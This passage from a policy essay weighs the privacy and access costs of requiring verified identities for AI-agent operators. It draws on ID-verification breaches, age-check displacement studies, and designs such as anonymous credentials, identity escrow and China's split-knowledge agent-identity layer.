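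A mistaken ban does more harm when it applies to a person rather than an ordinary account, because someone who loses their only credential can't open another account. Under the illustrative figures, a platform that banned every account holder it linked to harm would be wrong in 40% of cases. It would need to suspend the agents first, show their owner the evidence and let a human reviewer hear an appeal before banning them. Some bans should still expire, because people who caused harm through carelessness may learn to supervise their agents better.

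## What verification costs in privacy and access, and designs that lower the cost

Most people who pass an identity check would never have misused an agent, yet they suffer most of the harm it does to privacy and access. In the earlier example, a service had a million verified agents and 100 malicious owners. If each agent has a different owner, the service holds records on about 10,000 innocent people for every malicious one. A breach can expose their data, and the check can wrongly reject them and deny them access. Some will avoid the check by moving to a worse service.

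### When identity records leak

On 1 September 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a criminal website called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licences. Brian Krebs, who runs the publication, found his licence there, along with those of nine friends and relatives. He traced the scans to IDScan, a Louisiana firm that checks licences for car rental companies, cannabis shops and other businesses.

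IDScan preliminarily estimates that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). That estimate and the number of stolen scans could both be right if the hackers took an average of 10 to 12 scans per person. But IDScan didn't explain its estimate and hadn't seen the full set of stolen data.

The breach was so large partly because IDScan kept the scans. IDScan says the hackers gained access in April 2026, but the scan of Krebs's licence was from June 2025, when he rented a car. If that date of access is right, IDScan had kept the scan for about ten months. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, found that IDScan keeps every record by default and that businesses on its cheapest plan can't change this.

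Stolen scans can also weaken other identity checks. Some of the Nexus files included infrared and ultraviolet images of licences' hidden security features, which forgers could copy to fool automated checks. A security researcher also told Krebs that the site could expose people fleeing domestic violence, who could still be recognised by their faces after moving.

Even a trivial identity check can put an important document at risk. Schneier on Security's *One Million Passports Leaked Online* (June 2026) described a leak of almost a million passports that cannabis dispensaries had used to verify customers.

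The best-known breach linked to a real-name rule is the July 2011 attack on Nate and Cyworld, two South Korean sites. Hackers took names, phone numbers and resident registration numbers, and AP's *SKorea* (2011) put the number of victims at about 35 million. The Korea Times reported that this was the total number of users and that it was unclear how many of them the attack had affected. The following month, Index on Censorship's *South Korea* (2011) reported that the government would go ahead with plans to scrap the real-name system.

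The real-name rule's contribution to the breach is disputed. Inside Privacy argued that the rule made the breach worse. But The Korea Times (2010) reported that sites were collecting resident registration numbers before the rule existed, and that a separate law on online transactions required companies to keep them. Hackers might therefore have found much the same data without the rule. The rule did give sites another reason to keep the data, because it required them to store identity records.

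Discord, a chat platform, lost users' identity documents through a contractor in September 2025. The attackers claimed to have 2.1 million ID photos, while Discord put the number of affected users at about 70,000 (Dissent, 2025, *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach*). Discord blamed 5CA, its customer support contractor, but 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems, according to Cyber Daily. When several companies handle an ID, its owner may find it hard to learn which one exposed it.

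These cases are part of a longer list of 88 incidents since 2011, compiled by Mysterium VPN and summarised in *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026). Mysterium sells a tool that people use to avoid identity checks. Of the 88 incidents, 41 exposed source material such as ID scans, selfies or fingerprints. One incident involved the French agency that issues identity documents and affected 11.7 million people. Mysterium's confirmed total is 2.15 billion records, but Biometric Update reports that the verification firm IDMerit disputes having exposed a billion records. If the total includes those, one disputed incident accounts for nearly half of it.

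### What Anthropic and Persona keep

Anthropic decides how long its contractor Persona keeps Claude users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Persona may use the data to verify people and improve its fraud prevention. Neither company may use the data for marketing, and Anthropic says it doesn't train models on it.

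Outsiders can obtain the records through valid legal process, such as a court order. Anthropic promises on its help page to delete the data within set limits but doesn't give a number of days. For comparison, Fortune (2026) reports that in a small trial of Persona's checks on Discord, data could be stored for up to seven days.

Persona was one of five companies that received a letter from members of Congress in November 2026 asking how they secure, share and retain data. It is also on Mysterium's list for exposing configuration files for its website, which is much less serious than leaking passports.

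American law does more to require identity checks than to limit what companies keep afterwards. Illinois, for instance, requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's ID but sets no deadline for deleting the scan. Krebs cites a review of 26 companies that make ID-checking products, which found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images.

### What an agent's records add

An agent's records can show why someone made a payment, as well as the payee and amount that a bank would have on file. If someone uses an agent to deal with an illness, the bank may see a payment to a clinic, while the agent's logs may include the symptoms, the clinics the agent compared and the message it drafted to the person's employer. A verified-operator requirement can attach a legal name to those logs.

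*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that if an agent uses the same public identifier everywhere, the services it visits can combine their logs. Even if no single company holds the whole record and the logs contain no name, the appointments an agent books for one household soon reveal whose agent it is.

Governments and criminals could both use such records. In their letter to the identity companies, the members of Congress warned that foreign adversaries can increasingly infer Americans' behaviour from commercial data linked to government credentials (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). Those adversaries would learn far more from agents' logs than from a record of who entered a cannabis shop.

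### People who hold back or can't get in

The Constitutional Court of Korea held that having to identify yourself to a website before posting restricts anonymous speech, even if the website tells nobody. It rejected the communications regulator's argument that the country's real-name rule left anonymous speech intact because readers saw only nicknames. By the same reasoning, someone might hesitate to have an agent research a union or draft a complaint about the police if the agent's provider has a copy of their passport.

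It is unclear how many people would hold back. The Korean studies described earlier found effects ranging from a fall in participation of about 4% to a collapse, and participant counts can't show which opinions disappeared. Wikis that began requiring accounts lost about six good edits for every bad one they avoided, even though users didn't have to give their names.

Others would be willing to identify themselves but can't. The World Bank estimates that hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Having some proof may not be enough either. Anthropic, for instance, rejects damaged documents, digital driver's licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone who has lost their licence and is waiting for a replacement could fail the check.

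Checks also reject people with valid documents. Anthropic says a better photo or a different ID resolves most failures, and it offers a form for people who have used up their attempts. But even a low rate of wrongful rejection affects many people. Suppose a check turns away 1% of honest applicants after all their attempts. Among a million applicants, 100 of them malicious, it would reject about 10,000 honest people. Even if it stopped every malicious applicant, about 99% of the people it rejected would be honest.

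Users who appeal a decision about their age can also risk having their ID stolen. The ID photos taken in the Discord breach came from users who had made such appeals. Britain had begun requiring age checks under its Online Safety Act two months earlier, and PC Gamer linked the breach to pressure on businesses to adopt such checks. Discord's figure of 70,000 covers users worldwide and doesn't show how many were British.

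### Lawful users move too

The best evidence on how ordinary users respond to identity checks comes from age checks on pornography sites. Since 2023, more than 20 US states have required websites with substantial adult content to verify that visitors are adults. Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied the effect on Google searches in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), a later version of which was published as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026). They compared each state that passed a law with a mix of states that hadn't, weighted to match its earlier search patterns.

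Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%. Searches for the largest site that didn't comply were up 48.1%, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another state or country, were up 23.6%. The Phoenix Center found that VPN searches jumped 47% in the first week and that the increase lasted about 20 weeks.

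These figures don't give a displacement share, because they are percentages of different totals. If both sites had 100 searches before the law, the complying site lost 51 and the other gained 48, a share of 0.94. If the non-complying site started with only 50, it gained 24, and the share is 0.47. Searches only approximate visits, though Lang and colleagues found the two strongly correlated.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured browsing time directly. Of every 100 hours that people spent on top adult sites before the restrictions, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. The other 50 hours divided as follows:

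| What happened to the time on restricted sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites without restrictions | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Four-fifths of the affected time continued in some form. However, the restricted sites in this study blocked everyone in the state, so adults willing to show ID there couldn't do so. A check that people can pass should displace fewer of them.

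Most of these users were presumably adults doing something legal, and some of their alternatives were riskier. The Phoenix Center warns that some VPNs, especially free ones, pose significant privacy and security risks. Zeve Sanderson, one of Lang's co-authors, said the laws appear to push people towards sites that may be less regulated and more dangerous, according to Reason.

An identity check would probably drive away a smaller share of an AI company's customers than of a pornography site's visitors, because people have less reason to hide most uses of an agent and many of the company's customers have already given it a payment card. Those who left might use a downloaded model with weaker safeguards, or a reseller that may sell their conversations. An honest person who switched to such a reseller could end up with less privacy than if they had shown a passport.

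### Keeping less, or proving less

The simplest way to reduce these privacy risks is to use an ID scan to reach a yes-or-no decision and then delete it, as Craig Keefner, the analyst behind the review of 26 companies, recommends. The company then can't leak the image. But if it also deletes the name, nobody can use the check to identify the person later.

A service can avoid seeing a person's documents by accepting an anonymous credential. As with a personhood credential, an issuer checks the documents once, and the person's device then sends services a zero-knowledge proof. But this proof can establish any single fact the issuer has signed, such as that the person is an adult, and the service learns nothing else.

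If each proof looks unrelated to the last, services can't combine their records to follow a person, but they also can't recognise someone they have banned. A separate, lasting pseudonym on each service, such as personhood credentials provide, lets a service enforce its bans without making it possible to combine records across services.

The European Union's digital identity wallet gives users similar control over what they disclose. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* raises two objections to using the wallet for agents. An agent may make thousands of decisions, so its owner can't practically approve each disclosure. And if the owner refuses to cooperate after causing harm, the wallet has no built-in way for a court to find out who they are.

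### Names that only a legal order can reveal

Identity escrow lets a court recover the name of the person behind an agent while keeping it from the services the agent uses. In the cryptographic version, several organisations each hold part of a key, and a minimum number of them, such as any three of five, must cooperate to reveal a name.

Dividing the key among five organisations, so that three must agree to reveal a name, makes abuse harder if the organisations are independent. If each had a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request, a single organisation holding the whole key would reveal the name 10% of the time, but at least three of the five would agree only about 0.9% of the time. Dividing the key adds little protection against a government that can give orders to all five.

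China's agent-identity layer instead divides the information between two state bodies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of organisations that operate it, calls this split-knowledge binding. For an individual, it works as follows:

1. The person opens an app from the State Information Center, which sends them to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
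2. The ministry checks their face and identity. It returns a confirmation and a reference number, but no name.
3. The Center links the reference number to the agent's cryptographic key and issues the agent a credential. The ministry never learns which agent it is.
4. When a service demands proof, the agent shows that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. The service keeps a record of the proof.
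5. To trace the agent, a legal authority first orders the Center to provide the reference number. It then orders the ministry to provide the name that goes with it.

The Center holds agents' records without their owners' names, which are kept by the ministry's service, so a hacker who broke into only one of them would not find out which agents belong to whom. Breaking into the ministry's service would still expose people's names and could be a serious identity breach.

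The operators planned to launch the system in the third quarter of 2026, and their paper contains no results from its use. Using it is voluntary under current law, though services can require it. Because the ministry verifies each person only once, someone paid to act as a front can register any number of agents afterwards.

### The price of being harder to name

The less easily anyone can connect a credential to a person, the weaker the threat of a fine or lawsuit. Caps and bans depend on something else, namely whether a service can recognise the same person again:

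| Design | Can the service cap or ban a person? | Who can find out the name? |
|---|---|---|
| Service keeps the legal name | Yes | The service, a court, or a hacker who breaks in |
| Anonymous proof that looks new each time | No | Nobody, from the proof alone |
| One lasting pseudonym per person on each service | Yes | Nobody, unless the system adds escrow |
| Lasting pseudonym with divided escrow | Yes | Enough key holders acting together |
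| China's split-knowledge layer | No, only a particular agent | An authority that can compel both state bodies |

In the previous section's illustrative figures, verification raised the chance that a harmful act leads to punishment from 1.8% to 7.2%. If victims or police obtained the necessary legal order in only a quarter of cases, the chance would fall back to 1.8%. Bans on pseudonymous offenders would work as well as before, because they don't require a legal order.

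A lasting pseudonym therefore preserves most of what verification can do against spam and repeat offenders. It does much less for someone like Shambaugh, who wanted to hold a person responsible for a single act. Escrow would help him if he could persuade a court to open it.

China's design gives up some benefits of a pseudonym. A service sees each agent's identifier but nothing that connects it to the owner's other agents, so a banned operator can return under a new identifier. The State Information Center can see that connection and cut off all of a person's agents at once. It is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that it isn't settled which agencies can ask or how the person could appeal.

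### Who could abuse the power to unmask

A government could use this power to find its critics. In China, the authorities can lawfully compel both bodies to cooperate, and no technical barrier stops them from doing so improperly. The person traced is not told. Each body may log its own half of a trace, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to see whom the authorities identified. Keeping the bodies separate protects users from a curious official, but it also makes systematic abuse harder to detect.

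A tracing power created for serious crimes may later be used for civil disputes or routine surveillance. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* recommends an independent overseer, legal authority that expires unless renewed, and a published count of traces.

Private parties could misuse the power to request an operator's name too. A company could use it to silence an agent that publishes accurate criticism of it, and an abusive former partner could use it by inventing a complaint. A court could require evidence of harm before ordering disclosure, and let the operator object through the service without revealing their name. Both steps would slow down genuine victims. Suspending the agent first and deciding about the name later can handle urgent cases, such as an agent that is still emptying someone's bank account.
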